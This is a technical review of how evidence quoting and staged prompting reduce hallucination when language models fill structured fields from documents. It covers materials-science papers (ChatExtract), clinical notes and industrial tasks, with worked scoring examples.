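# Quoting evidence and prompting in stages to reduce hallucination in structured extraction by language models

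## How extraction goes wrong and how the two defences work

Structured extraction is the task of filling a fixed set of fields from a document. Someone reviewing drug trials may want the drug, the dose and the number of patients from each report; a maker of car parts may want the manufacturer and the defect from each recall notice. The user writes a schema, which gives every field a name, a data type and a plain-language definition, and sends it to a large language model with the document and a short prompt. The model returns one record, usually in JSON (a text format that other programs can read), which becomes a row in a table. The model works from these instructions alone, without the hand-written rules or task-specific models that earlier software needed. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to a measuring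 instrument.

It is now easy to get model output in the right format. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, describes a setting that makes the output fit a schema, but the values can still be wrong. The guide warns that the model may hallucinate when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to fit the schema. The setting also makes every field compulsory, so if a field allows only a number, the model will return a number. To let the model leave a field empty, the designer has to list "null" among the permitted values.

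In this report, a hallucination is a returned value that the source document does not support, even if the value is true. A model that correctly supplies a trial's country from memory has still hallucinated if the source document never mentions the country. Two common defences are evidence quoting and staged prompting. Evidence quoting requires the model to quote the passage that supports each value. Staged prompting splits the task into steps, such as finding, extracting and checking, and runs them in separate model calls or conversation turns. Many systems use both defences, which makes it hard to tell which one reduced hallucination.

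### Four errors

The most obvious error is inventing a value for a field that the document doesn't state. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for extracting fields from document images, gives the example of an address that appears nowhere on the page.

A value can also come from the wrong place. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, studied tools that collect bandgaps, an energy that governs how a material conducts electricity. The errors they list include numbers from the paper that measure something else, materials that the paper mentions without giving a bandgap, and pairs of materials with their values swapped. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports a record in which a Pockels coefficient, which describes how an electric field changes a crystal's optical properties, was labelled as a piezoelectric coefficient,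 which concerns mechanical strain. In cases like these, the number may be copied correctly but attached to the wrong material or property.

Unsupported inference is harder to define. Megahed and colleagues imagine a maintenance report which states that a motor overheated but gives no cause. The right entry for "root cause" is "unknown", but a failed cooling system is a natural guess. A model that enters this guess starts from a stated fact but infers more than the document supports. Whether an inference counts as an error depends on who wrote the gold record, the reference answer against which an extraction is scored. In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025), values reached by correct reasoning count as right answers, though some of them would count as errors in a stricter study.

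The fourth error is omission, where the record lacks a value that the document states. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates omission from hallucination because losing true information and adding false information do different damage downstream. It also distinguishes a field that is explicitly null from one that is absent from the output, since only an explicit null shows that the model answered that there was no value. People are more likely to check an empty cell than a wrong number in a full column, because the wrong number looks like the values around it.

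Under the definition above, the first three errors are all hallucinations, but many authors use the word more narrowly. Ferguson and colleagues use it only for a value returned where the gold record has an explicit null. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of accident reports from building sites, uses it only for output that matches no string in the source, so it would not count a number copied from the wrong row. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

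### Quote or abstain

Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, put evidence quoting into formal terms. BatteryLake is a collection of public datasets on battery ageing, and the facts it needs about each one, such as cell chemistry and nominal capacity, lie scattered over web pages and papers. For every field *f*, the extractor returns four things:

- *v*, which is either a value from the field's permitted range or the symbol ⊥, meaning abstention;
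- *e*, a span of text copied verbatim from a source;
- *s*, the source from which the span comes;
- *c*, a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Whenever the extractor returns a value *v* (*v* ≠ ⊥), the quoted evidence *e* must occur in the source *s* and must entail *v*, meaning that anyone who accepts *e* has to accept *v*. Under this rule, the extractor should return as many values as it can while keeping the error rate among them below a set bound.

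Here *v\** is the gold answer, which may be ⊥. Zhu and colleagues list four outcomes: correct extraction (*v* = *v\** ≠ ⊥), incorrect extraction, correct abstention (*v* = *v\** = ⊥, though the paper misprints the second equals sign) and hallucination (*v* ≠ ⊥ while *v\** = ⊥). They do not separately name omission, where *v* = ⊥ and *v\** ≠ ⊥. This fits the design, which puts fidelity to the evidence ahead of coverage.

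The procedure runs in two passes. In the first, the model tries to fill every field from the dataset's own web page. It must quote the page or abstain, and it may not fill gaps from general knowledge, for example by inferring the chemistry from the dataset's name. A program then searches the page for each quotation and replaces the value with ⊥ if the quotation is not there. The second pass uses the companion paper and covers only fields that are still empty or have low confidence. A value from the paper replaces an earlier one only if its confidence is strictly higher. A human reviewer checks fields with low confidence or conflicting sources.

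Zhu and colleagues expect the string search to turn most hallucinations into detectable failures, though they report no accuracy figures for the extractor. The search tests only whether *e* occurs in *s*. The prompt and the reviewers have to ensure that *e* entails *v*. But the reviewers mainly see fields to which the model gave low confidence, so a wrong value gets through if its quotation is genuine and the model's confidence is high.

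### Three questions about a quote

Ordinary software can test whether a quotation exists with a verbatim check, which searches for it in the source, either exactly or after tidying spaces and punctuation. The check takes little computation and no judgement, but it makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting good quotes. Software that turns a PDF into plain text tends to scramble tables, and *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) found that evidence drawn from tables and figures matched the extracted text less well than evidence from prose. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects facts about plants and animals, reports that some quotations failed the check because they came from a part of the database that it did not search, and others because they differed from the stored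 text in the escape characters that software inserts around quotation marks.

An obvious remedy is to accept near matches. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for cancer symptoms in clinical notes, applies a series of tests, starting with exact matching and ending with scores for word overlap and similar meaning. Looser tests keep good quotes that exact matching would reject, but they can also accept wrong ones. If 180 becomes 130 in a quotation of forty characters, more than 97 per cent of the characters still match, but the changed digit may make the extracted value wrong.

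Another approach prevents the model from inventing quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system in which the model marks the start of a quotation and must then copy the text word for word from the retrieved documents. Every quotation therefore passes a verbatim check. In extraction, this means the check can no longer catch invented values. It catches one only when the model has also made up a passage to support it, and a model that has to copy a real passage will support the invented value with a real but irrelevant quotation.

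Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test whether a passage *P* supports a statement *s* by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". The statement has to make sense on its own, so "he was 25 years old" must first become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Likewise, an extracted value such as "240" must be expanded into a statement, such as "The trial randomised 240 patients", before anyone can ask whether a quotation supports it.

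The test leaves room for disagreement about inference. Rashkin and colleagues accept the statement about Harrison's age as supported by a passage that gives only a birth date and a release date, so the listener has to subtract. They still list it among cases that may be difficult to judge, along with a total running time for the *Lord of the Rings* films, which requires addition and knowing that the three films in the passage make up the trilogy. Menick and colleagues set a stricter standard for their raters. The evidence has to convince the rater that the whole answer is true, and an answer counts as unsupported if the rater needs any extra information. The choice of standard matters a good deal for scientific and medical fields, where a passage often gives the parts of a sum but not the total.

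Software can do some of this checking. The checker in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) compares the numbers and units in a value with those in its quotation, and for certain fields it also requires particular words. This catches a value of 20 attached to a quote containing 30, but the checker cannot judge meaning in general. *VERGE* uses a second layer to check whether a passage that is in the note makes the claim clinically valid.

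Any scheme that relies on quotes is weaker for blank and negative entries, because no single passage proves that a document fails to mention something. An abstention therefore comes without a quote, and checking quotes will not reveal an omission. For negative findings, *VERGE* searches the note for evidence of the opposite and accepts the negative if it finds none, so it can accept a wrong negative when the search misses evidence.

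A model may produce a value from what it learned in training and then quote a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document was given to the model, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that says so. That citation is correct even if the document had no effect on the answer. The output alone doesn't show whether it had an effect, but an experiment can. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes a source from the input and checks whether the answer or its citations change. Menick and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the evidence reflects the reason for the claim.

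If a quote exists and supports the value, the entry is right, whether or not the quoted passage influenced the model's answer. But influence bears on whether requiring quotes makes the model read more carefully or only makes its errors easier to find, and the order in which the model writes the quote and the value may affect that. Influence also matters for unusual documents. A model that recalls the standard dose of a drug will do well on most trials and badly on the one that tested half that dose, which may be the trial the reviewer most wanted.

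Quotes also help human reviewers diagnose errors. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes a pipeline for extraction from archived reports at Bayer and Roche that returned the source text and page number with every value. Curators could then tell whether the model had gone to the wrong section or misread the right one. Going to the wrong section usually pointed to a problem with document preparation or a vague task description, while misreading the right one usually pointed to the wording of the instructions for that field.

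### Splitting the work into stages

A staged system typically finds the relevant text, extracts values from it, attaches quotes, verifies them and removes what fails. Some systems put the quote first. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, suggests two arrangements. The model can copy out relevant quotes and then work only from those, or it can write its answer, look for a quote to support each claim, and retract claims for which it finds none. The guide also recommends explicitly allowing the model to say that it does not know. It gives no figures for any of these methods.

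The model first finds the relevant passage, because a short passage contains fewer numbers to confuse. But this step can lose the value to be extracted. Ning and colleagues explain that many systems cut a document into chunks and keep those most similar to the query. A cut in the wrong place can separate a material's name from its measurement, and later stages can then recover the value only by going back to the full document.

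*Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* attributes two opposite effects to splitting extraction into narrow steps, which gives each call less to do. With separate calls for different kinds of information, the model found values it had missed before, but it also tried more often to supply values that the source paper did not report. For example, a prompt about grain size alone implies that the source paper gives one. To limit the extra errors, the researchers added source tracking to the staged pipeline, then compared it with the same pipeline without tracking and with a single pass.

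A string search used for verification matches text without judging the extracted value. A second call to a language model can judge meaning, but it may repeat the first call's misreading. It can also give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model asked to review entries approved some that the researchers had deliberately put in the wrong columns, and gave page numbers for them.

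Some designs try to make up for a fallible checker by asking it repeatedly. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) has an extraction stage that aims for coverage and a validation stage that decides by majority vote what to discard. If each of *m* votes is right with probability *p* > ½, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 2·exp(−(*m*/2)(2*p* − 1)²). With *p* = 0.8 and 25 votes, this bound is about 2 per cent. It depends on the votes being independent, but repeated calls to one model about the same ambiguous sentence will tend to be wrong together. If the model misreads "screened" as "randomised" in all 25 calls, the majority vote will be wrong too.

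Removal can only turn values into blanks. It raises the share of correct values in the record if the removed values are wrong more often than the record as a whole, but recovering a value that the model missed requires some stage to try again. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) argues that a check after each stage can pass a correction forward, whereas a check at the end of a pipeline can detect an error but has no later stage to pass the correction to.

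Each extra stage can also lose correct values. If each of five stages preserves a correct value 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, about 77 per cent of correct values reach the end.

### Scoring, with an invented example

Three scores recur in this literature. Precision (*P*) is the share of returned values that are correct. Recall (*R*) is the share of values in the gold record that the system correctly returned. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which stays low if either is low. All three depend on what counts as a match, so *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting whether matching was strict or lenient. It also recommends a separate score for agreement between each value and its source passage, which none of the three measures.

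In this invented example, a trial report gives values for seven of the ten fields a reviewer wants. The model returns nine values, each with a quotation, and a program deletes any value whose quotation it cannot find in the report.

| Field | In the report | Returned by the model | After the quote check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | drug X | drug X | kept |
| Daily dose | 20 mg | 20 mg | kept |
| Patients randomised | 180 | 240 | kept, still wrong |
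| Mean age | 54 years | 54 years | removed, though correct |
| Follow-up | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | kept |
| Main outcome | blood pressure | blood pressure | kept |
| Country | Norway | Norway | kept |
| Funder | not stated | a drug company | removed |
| Randomisation method | not stated | computer-generated list | removed |
| Blinding of assessors | not stated | empty | empty |

Before the check, six of the nine returned values are correct, so precision is 6/9 (0.67). The report contains seven values, so recall is 6/7 (0.86), and F1 is 0.75. The check removes both invented values, because the model made up the sentences it quoted for them. It also removes the mean age, which was correct but came from a table that the PDF software had scrambled. Five of the six remaining values are correct, so precision rises to 5/6 (0.83) and recall falls to 5/7 (0.71). F1 rises only slightly, to 0.77.

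Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, the scoring rules for an early series of extraction contests, gives a general form of the F score, (β² + 1)*PR*/(β²*P* + *R*), where β sets the importance of recall (*R*) relative to precision (*P*). The check raises the score from 0.70 to 0.81 if precision matters twice as much as recall (β = 0.5), but lowers it from 0.81 to 0.74 if recall matters twice as much as precision (β = 2).

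None of these scores counts the blinding field, which the model correctly left empty. Chinchor and Sundheim deliberately excluded correct blanks because immature systems often leave most fields empty and would have scored highly as a result. That rule makes sense for a contest, but it leaves out much of what a quote-or-abstain design is meant to achieve. The record has one of the report's three unstated fields right before the check and all three right afterwards, but this improvement affects the scores only through precision. Ning and colleagues do count correct blanks, at the level of whole papers, with a measure they call null-precision, which is the share of papers without relevant data for which a tool correctly returned nothing.

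The number of patients is wrong throughout. The model's quotation, "We screened 240 patients", appears word for word in the report and contains the same number as the field, so neither searching the report for the quotation nor comparing the numbers would catch the error. A rule that the quotation for this field must contain the word "randomised" would catch it. Precision would then be 5/5 and F1 0.83, but recall would stay at 5/7 because the rule would delete 240 without supplying the correct number, 180.

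## Materials data from research papers, with follow-up questions

Materials scientists took up staged prompting early. Much of their data is in the running text of papers, as simple facts that each consist of a material, a value and a unit. Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, described ChatExtract, which collects these facts sentence by sentence. A program asks a chat model whether a sentence contains the wanted data, has the model extract them, and then asks follow-up questions that suggest the extraction may be wrong. Polak and Morgan also ran the method without the follow-up questions, which shows how much those questions contribute.

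### The prompts in order

Software first strips the formatting from the papers and splits the text into sentences. The first prompt has the model judge whether a sentence gives a value and a unit for the property. Even in papers found by keyword search, only about one sentence in a hundred does, so this step discards most sentences.

If the answer is yes, the program builds a short passage from the paper's title, the preceding sentence and the sentence itself. The sentence with the number often doesn't name the material, but the title or the preceding sentence usually does. Polak and Morgan found that the model extracted most accurately from the shortest text, and that the small gain in recall from longer passages was not worth the loss of precision.

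The program next prompts the model to determine whether the passage gives one value or several. If there is only one, the model has little to mix up, so the program requests the value, the unit and the material in separate prompts and accepts the answers without checking them. Each prompt specifies how to answer if the item is missing, and the program discards the passage if any item is missing.

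The program checks passages with several values more closely. The model first puts the data in a table. The program then goes through the table field by field, warns the model that it may contain mistakes, and asks whether the passage gives this value for this material. In an invented example, the passage reads "TiN has a bulk modulus of 290 GPa and a shear modulus of 190 GPa, while ZrN has a bulk modulus of 250 GPa." If the model has listed 190 GPa as a bulk modulus, it can answer "no" when asked about that value. The program discards the whole sentence after a single "no", so the two correct values are lost too.

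The model must answer these questions with only yes or no, so that the program can act on the answers. The program sends all the prompts for a passage in one conversation, so the model can refer to its earlier answers. It still repeats the passage in every prompt, because the model attends less to fine detail as a conversation grows. Polak and Morgan developed the wording by trial and error, and found that telling the model more about the property usually made the results worse.

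### The bulk modulus test

The main test used bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. It is easy to confuse with other quantities because the same papers often report Young's modulus and shear modulus, which have similar names, similar values and the same units. The papers may also mention the pressure at which a measurement was taken.

Polak and Morgan labelled sentences from the papers by hand until they had 100 that gave a bulk modulus, with 179 data points among them. They also labelled 9,164 sentences as irrelevant and kept only the 1,912 that contained a number, because the model never returned data from a sentence without one. An extraction counted as correct only if the value and unit matched exactly and the name identified the same material. Anything the model returned from an irrelevant passage counted as an error.

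| Model and version of the method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full method | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4, no follow-up questions | 42.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-3.5, full method | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5, no follow-up questions | 26.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5, new conversation for each prompt | 70.0% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA2-chat (70B), full method | 61.5% | 62.9% |

For comparison, ChemDataExtractor2, a tool that relies on hand-written rules, reached 57 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall on the same passages.

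Converted to counts, the percentages show that GPT-4 returned about 415 values without follow-up questions, of which 177 were correct. With the questions, it returned about 173, of which 157 were correct. The questions removed about 220 wrong values and 20 right ones. For GPT-3.5, they removed about 340 wrong values and 23 right ones.

Starting a new conversation for each prompt lowered GPT-3.5's recall by 10.7 points and left its overall precision almost unchanged. Polak and Morgan attribute the drop to the model rejecting too many correct values when the questions were not linked in one conversation. They did not repeat this test on GPT-4, to save time and money.

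In these ablations, Polak and Morgan removed the follow-up questions altogether but did not compare doubtful wording with neutral wording. A plain request to check each value might have worked as well as one that hints at a mistake. They also kept the relevance prompt and the split between single and multiple values in every run, so the contribution of those stages is unknown.

### Why the empty passages matter so much

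Almost all of GPT-4's wrong values came from passages that gave no bulk modulus. When a passage did give one, GPT-4 was right about 99 per cent of the time, even without follow-up questions. Polak and Morgan conclude that the questions mainly stop the model from hallucinating data that the passage doesn't contain. Since the model returned nothing from sentences without numbers, many of these hallucinations were probably numbers that appeared in the text but referred to something else. Searching the source for them would not have caught the error.

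The measured benefit therefore depends on how many empty passages the test contains. Suppose a model returns *C* correct values and *W* wrong ones from the passages with data, and an average of *r* wrong values from each of *E* empty passages. Then

precision = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *rE*).

For GPT-4 without follow-up questions, *C* is 177, *W* is 1 and *r* is about 0.124, or one wrong value for every eight empty passages. With follow-up questions, *C* is 157, *W* is close to zero and *r* is about 0.008, or one wrong value for every 120. The next table uses these rates to estimate the scores for other numbers of empty passages, keeping the same 100 passages with data.

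| Empty passages | Precision with questions | Precision without | F1 with questions | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1,912 (the actual test) | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

When every passage contains data, almost the only effect of the follow-up questions is to discard correct values. They raise F1 only when there are at least about 190 empty passages for every 100 with data. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, which many designers would consider balanced, the questions would have lowered F1.

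The mix in the actual test was realistic, since it came from reading real papers until 100 relevant sentences were found. But *r* depends on which empty passages the model sees. Polak, Modi and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible, Model-Agnostic Method for Materials Data Extraction from Text*, found that keeping only sentences with a unit of pressure cut the candidates for bulk modulus to less than 20 per cent of the original set without losing a relevant one. A filter like this takes little compute and would remove many empty passages. It would keep the most misleading ones, though, such as a sentence giving a shear modulus in gigapascals, so *r* would rise as *E* fell.

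ChatExtract omits the follow-up questions for tables, where Polak and Morgan expected few errors. The model decides whether a table contains the property, then extracts the data. GPT-4 reached 91 per cent precision and 89 per cent recall on 500 data points from tables. Most of the errors came from tables scrambled in the conversion to plain text.

### From sentences to whole papers

Polak and Morgan also built a full database of critical cooling rates, the slowest rates at which molten alloys can cool and still form a glass. They ran ChatExtract on 684 papers and compared the output with a hand-made record of 721 entries. Precision was 76.9 per cent and recall 63.1 per cent. Many of the errors were partial, such as leaving out a "less than" sign, giving only one end of a range, or shortening "Zr-based metallic glasses" to "metallic glasses". When Polak and Morgan kept only entries with an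 exact composition and a single number, precision rose to 91.9 per cent and recall to 84.2 per cent. Those figures are close to the bulk modulus results but cover fewer than half of the entries in the hand-made record.

The three-sentence passage can also leave out the name of the measured material, if the paper describes its samples in another section. Extracting conditions such as temperature adds to this problem, because the passage may lack those too. Polak and Morgan explain how to add prompts for such conditions but did not measure how well those prompts work.

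They also did not test evidence quoting. ChatExtract never asks for a quotation, and it can trace a value without one because the program already has the three sentences it sent. Extraction from clinical notes combines this kind of self-checking with quoted evidence.

Ning and colleagues gave the method a harder test. They adapted its prompts and ran them on 200 randomly chosen materials papers, only 37 of which contained bandgap values (220 in total). They replaced GPT-4 with three open models that run on local computers. They also ran the same models in LangChain, a framework that retrieves chunks of each paper and uses a single extraction prompt. The table gives ranges for LangChain because they tried it with two retrieval models.

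| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | Empty papers left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | ChatExtract | 7% | 13% | 58% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | LangChain | 5–10% | 4–7% | 64–67% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | ChatExtract | 48% | 11% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | LangChain | 45–53% | 12–15% | 94–98% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | ChatExtract | 43% | 20% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | LangChain | 34–39% | 11–13% | 94–96% |

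Doubt-raising questions do not appear to be the main protection against hallucination. With the two stronger models, ChatExtract correctly returned nothing for papers with no values to extract only slightly more often than LangChain, and with Llama 2 it did so less often. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method. Size alone did not explain the differences between models, since the smaller Qwen model found more values with ChatExtract than the much larger Llama 3.1. This fits a conclusion of the review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026), that model size alone is not the most direct predictor of extraction performance.

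This comparison does not isolate the effect of the follow-up questions, because the two methods also give the model different text. Small differences between them may also be due to chance, because the error bars on precision for the better tools run from 6 to 12 points. The difference in computing time is much clearer. With the same model, ChatExtract took roughly 13 to 25 times as much as LangChain, because it questions the model about one sentence at a time.

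Recall was low partly because about a third of the values needed information from more than one sentence, where ChatExtract did poorly. But no tool found more than a quarter of the values even when a single sentence named one material and one bandgap. Ning and colleagues' strict scoring also lowered recall. They counted a value as wrong if the model dropped an "approximately" sign or left out a detail needed to identify the material, such as its magnetic phase. Their scores are not directly comparable with Polak and Morgan's, because the scoring, model and property all differed.

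### Newer models

Chandrasekhar, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026), in *Material Database Agent*, returned to the bulk modulus benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Their one short prompt told ten copies of the model to read the passages and extract the materials and values, and they asked no follow-up questions. Precision was 99.23 per cent and recall 100 per cent.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues do not specify whether their test included the 1,912 empty passages. If it did, a plain prompt to a newer model beat the whole ChatExtract procedure on GPT-4, and follow-up questions would have had very few errors left to remove. If it covered only the 100 passages with data, the result adds little, because GPT-4 without follow-up questions already had about 99 per cent precision and recall on those. They prompted for values from each row and made no provision for rows without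 any, which hints that the test covered only passages with data. The scoring must also have differed, since no whole number of errors added to 179 correct values gives a precision of 99.23 per cent. Polak and Morgan put their test data online, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers.

The same model did much worse on whole papers. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had it build a database on metal 3D printing from the papers' text and figures, then compared 100 rows with a published dataset. Its precision was 96 per cent for the energy delivered per millimetre, which papers mostly state in the text, but 39 per cent for the depth of the melted zone, which they often show only in a plot. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared the output of Claude Opus 4.5 with that of Gemini 3 Pro. Their agreement score across 30 articles was about 89 per cent overall,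 but only 48 per cent on data from figures. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right, but this much disagreement means many of the figure readings are wrong or ambiguous.

Some recent projects rely on ordinary software for checking. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes PERLA, a database of solar cells that updates itself from new papers. Text filters first select the relevant papers without using a language model. Over 106 days, they narrowed 91,387 papers to 311, of which 75 were free to download. A language model then fills a fixed schema from each paper in a single call.

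Two checks follow. The first searches the paper for every extracted number, and allows for rounding and changes of unit, so that an efficiency of 21.3 per cent passes if the paper contains "21.3", "21%" or "0.213". The program deletes any number it cannot find. Such a generous search will let through many wrong values, because a short number is likely to occur somewhere in a long paper. The second check uses a physical law. Under standard illumination, a cell's efficiency in per cent must equal

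current density × voltage × fill factor / 100,

with current density in milliamps per square centimetre, voltage in volts and fill factor in per cent. A cell with values of 25, 1.1 and 80 should have an efficiency of 22.0 per cent. If the model has copied 21.3 per cent from another cell in the same paper, the number search will accept it, but the physical check will discard the entry because the difference exceeds 0.2 points. This catches the misplaced values that a search for the number misses, though only for properties that obey a known equation.

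Shabih and colleagues tested the extraction on 20 papers describing 101 solar cells. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 all had precision above 90 per cent, even before the two checks. But the test scored a value only if the gold record also had one for that field, so a model could fill a blank field with an invented number without losing precision. All the test papers also described real solar cells, so the test left out the errors that ChatExtract's follow-up questions had mostly removed. Shabih and colleagues do not report how many errors each of their own checks caught.

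Neither Chandrasekhar and colleagues nor Shabih and colleagues ran the same model with and without follow-up questions, so their results cannot show whether GPT-4's gain carries over to newer models. The gain has probably shrunk, at least for short passages, since a model that makes fewer errors leaves fewer to correct. The loss of correct values may not shrink at the same rate, so the questions could end up doing more harm than good. A fair test would need a current model and many misleading empty passages.

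### Splitting tasks in industry

In other settings, splitting a task can make the output worse. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested several ways of prompting GPT-5 at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. One task was to write a software project plan from a long list of requirements. In the staged version, the first call extracted the facts from the request and the second wrote the plan from those facts alone. Over 100 runs of the same request, a judge model rated the staged plan better than a single-call plan 34 times, the same 25 times and worse 41 times.

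The staged plans tended to leave out monitoring, documentation and security. The first call had kept the named parts of the system but dropped requirements that applied to the whole project, and the second call could not recover them. When Freeman and colleagues gave the second call the original request as a checklist, the judge preferred the staged plan in 8 of 10 runs. ChatExtract avoids this problem by repeating the source passage in every prompt.

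Another staged design, by Freeman and colleagues, did well from the start. It used four separate calls to report on a system failure, one each for the diagnosis, severity rating, repair plan and final report. Each call also included the original description of the failure. The judge preferred this design to a single call in 80 of 100 runs and rated it worse in one.

They also tried a variant of the doubt-raising question that told the model to name exactly three flaws in its draft and then fix them. The judge, again GPT-5, preferred the revised version in all 10 runs. It had no reference answer, though, and may have preferred the revisions only because they were longer or tidier. Unlike ChatExtract's yes/no questions, this prompt doesn't let the model answer that the draft is fine, so the model may list matters of style when the facts are correct.

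## Clinical notes, with evidence found and checked by the same model

In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined evidence quoting with self-checking like that in ChatExtract. They had one model extract a list of items from a medical text, look for items it had missed, quote evidence for each item, and delete the items that the evidence did not support. They call this self-verification because the same model extracts and checks the items.

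### Four calls to one model

Each step is a separate call with its own prompt and uses the output of earlier steps. The first call extracts the items. The second looks for omissions before the checks, so anything it adds must pass them too. The third finds a short span of text for each item, and the fourth prunes the list.

In one example, the model lists liver fibrosis among a patient's diagnoses. The span it then quotes shows that the condition had been ruled out, so the last call deletes the diagnosis. A verbatim check would have passed this quote because it does appear in the note. Clinical notes mention many conditions that the patient doesn't have, such as ones a doctor suspected and then ruled out, or ones a relative has. In a long note, the model can easily miss the words that reverse the meaning, but in a one-line quote they are next to the name of the disease.

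Gero and colleagues tried the method on several tasks. One was to list the arms of a clinical trial, the groups that receive different treatments. For this they annotated 100 abstracts by hand, with one to five arms in each and 2.14 on average. For medications they used 105 snippets of clinical notes from an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, in which annotators had marked 340 pairs of a medication and its status, such as active or discontinued. They also extracted diagnosis codes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. The models did poorly at producing the codes directly, so the diagnoses were first extracted in words and then converted to codes.

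Self-verification raised F1 by an average of 0.056 across models and tasks. The gain varied considerably between tasks, as seen in GPT-4's scores. The table also includes a control that merged all the steps into one prompt.

| GPT-4, F1 | Plain extraction | All steps in one prompt | Four separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial arms | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.530 |
| Medication names | 0.884 | 0.850 | 0.910 |

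In an ablation on medication names, the omission step raised recall but lowered precision, and pruning did the opposite, so the method needs both. A designer who cares only about false entries could drop the omission step, but this would leave more blanks.

### The merged prompt

The control in the middle column is the most informative part of the study. It used a single prompt with instructions for the model to find missed medications, find a span of evidence for each one, and verify that each was a medication with the right status, all before giving its final answer. Gero and colleagues describe the results as slightly worse than plain extraction. For GPT-4, the score fell for medication names and hardly changed for trial arms.

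So the extra instructions alone did not produce the gain. It must come from using separate calls, but the control leaves at least two possible explanations. Separate calls make the model write out its evidence before it judges the items, whereas a model with the merged prompt may go straight to the final list. The full method also uses four calls instead of one, and extra computation can help in other ways. A baseline that extracted the list four times and kept the items that appeared on most of the lists would use about as much computation.

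Gero and colleagues compared the model's quotes with spans that people had marked. GPT-4's quotes overlapped with the human spans 93 per cent of the time. This shows that the model usually quoted from the right part of the note, but a quote can overlap with a marked span without supporting the extracted value. For example, if an annotator marks the whole sentence "Aspirin was stopped in May" and the model quotes only "Aspirin", the spans overlap, but the quote doesn't show whether the drug is active or discontinued. The measure can also be too harsh, because a quote from a later mention of the change would support the value without overlapping with the marked span.

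The paper's text also claims a gain of more than 0.3 for medication status, which would be far larger than any gain in the table above, but the paper's own tables do not show it. Neither the abstract of the published version nor the description of the public code, *clinical self verification*, gives a figure for it. Readers should give the claim no weight until someone reruns the experiment.

### A check written into the reasoning

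A later experiment seems to contradict the merged-prompt result, because its check was part of a single prompt and appeared to help. In *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning*, Luo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) extracted answers to the standard questions that emergency staff ask about a symptom, such as when it began, what provokes it and how severe it is. Their prompt took Llama 2 (13B) through the steps a physician might follow. To find the onset, the model first identified the patient's main complaint and then looked for a time expression attached to it.

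Luo and colleagues noticed that the model often reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. They added a step that told it to review its reasoning before deciding. According to their text, F1 for onset was 0.86 without this step and 0.94 with it.

Their table gives different numbers: 0.94 for the full prompt, 0.84 without the reasoning steps and 0.769 without self-verification. The labels on the two lower numbers are probably swapped. In the text, they report a 7 per cent benefit from adding the reasoning steps, which matches the rise from 0.769 to 0.84 if 0.769 belongs to the prompt with neither reasoning nor verification. If the labels are swapped, verification added 8 to 10 points, rather than the 17 that the printed labels imply.

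Either figure rests on little data. The test had only 63 onset answers, so 8 points is about five answers. Luo and colleagues ran the ablation only for onset, and the model's sampling settings made its output partly random. Llama 2 also graded the answers, though its grades for onset agreed well with a human's.

Worked examples may have mattered as much as the check. A prompt that defined onset but gave no examples scored 0.618. The prompt without reasoning steps scored at least 0.769 with a similar definition and three worked examples, two of which left the field empty.

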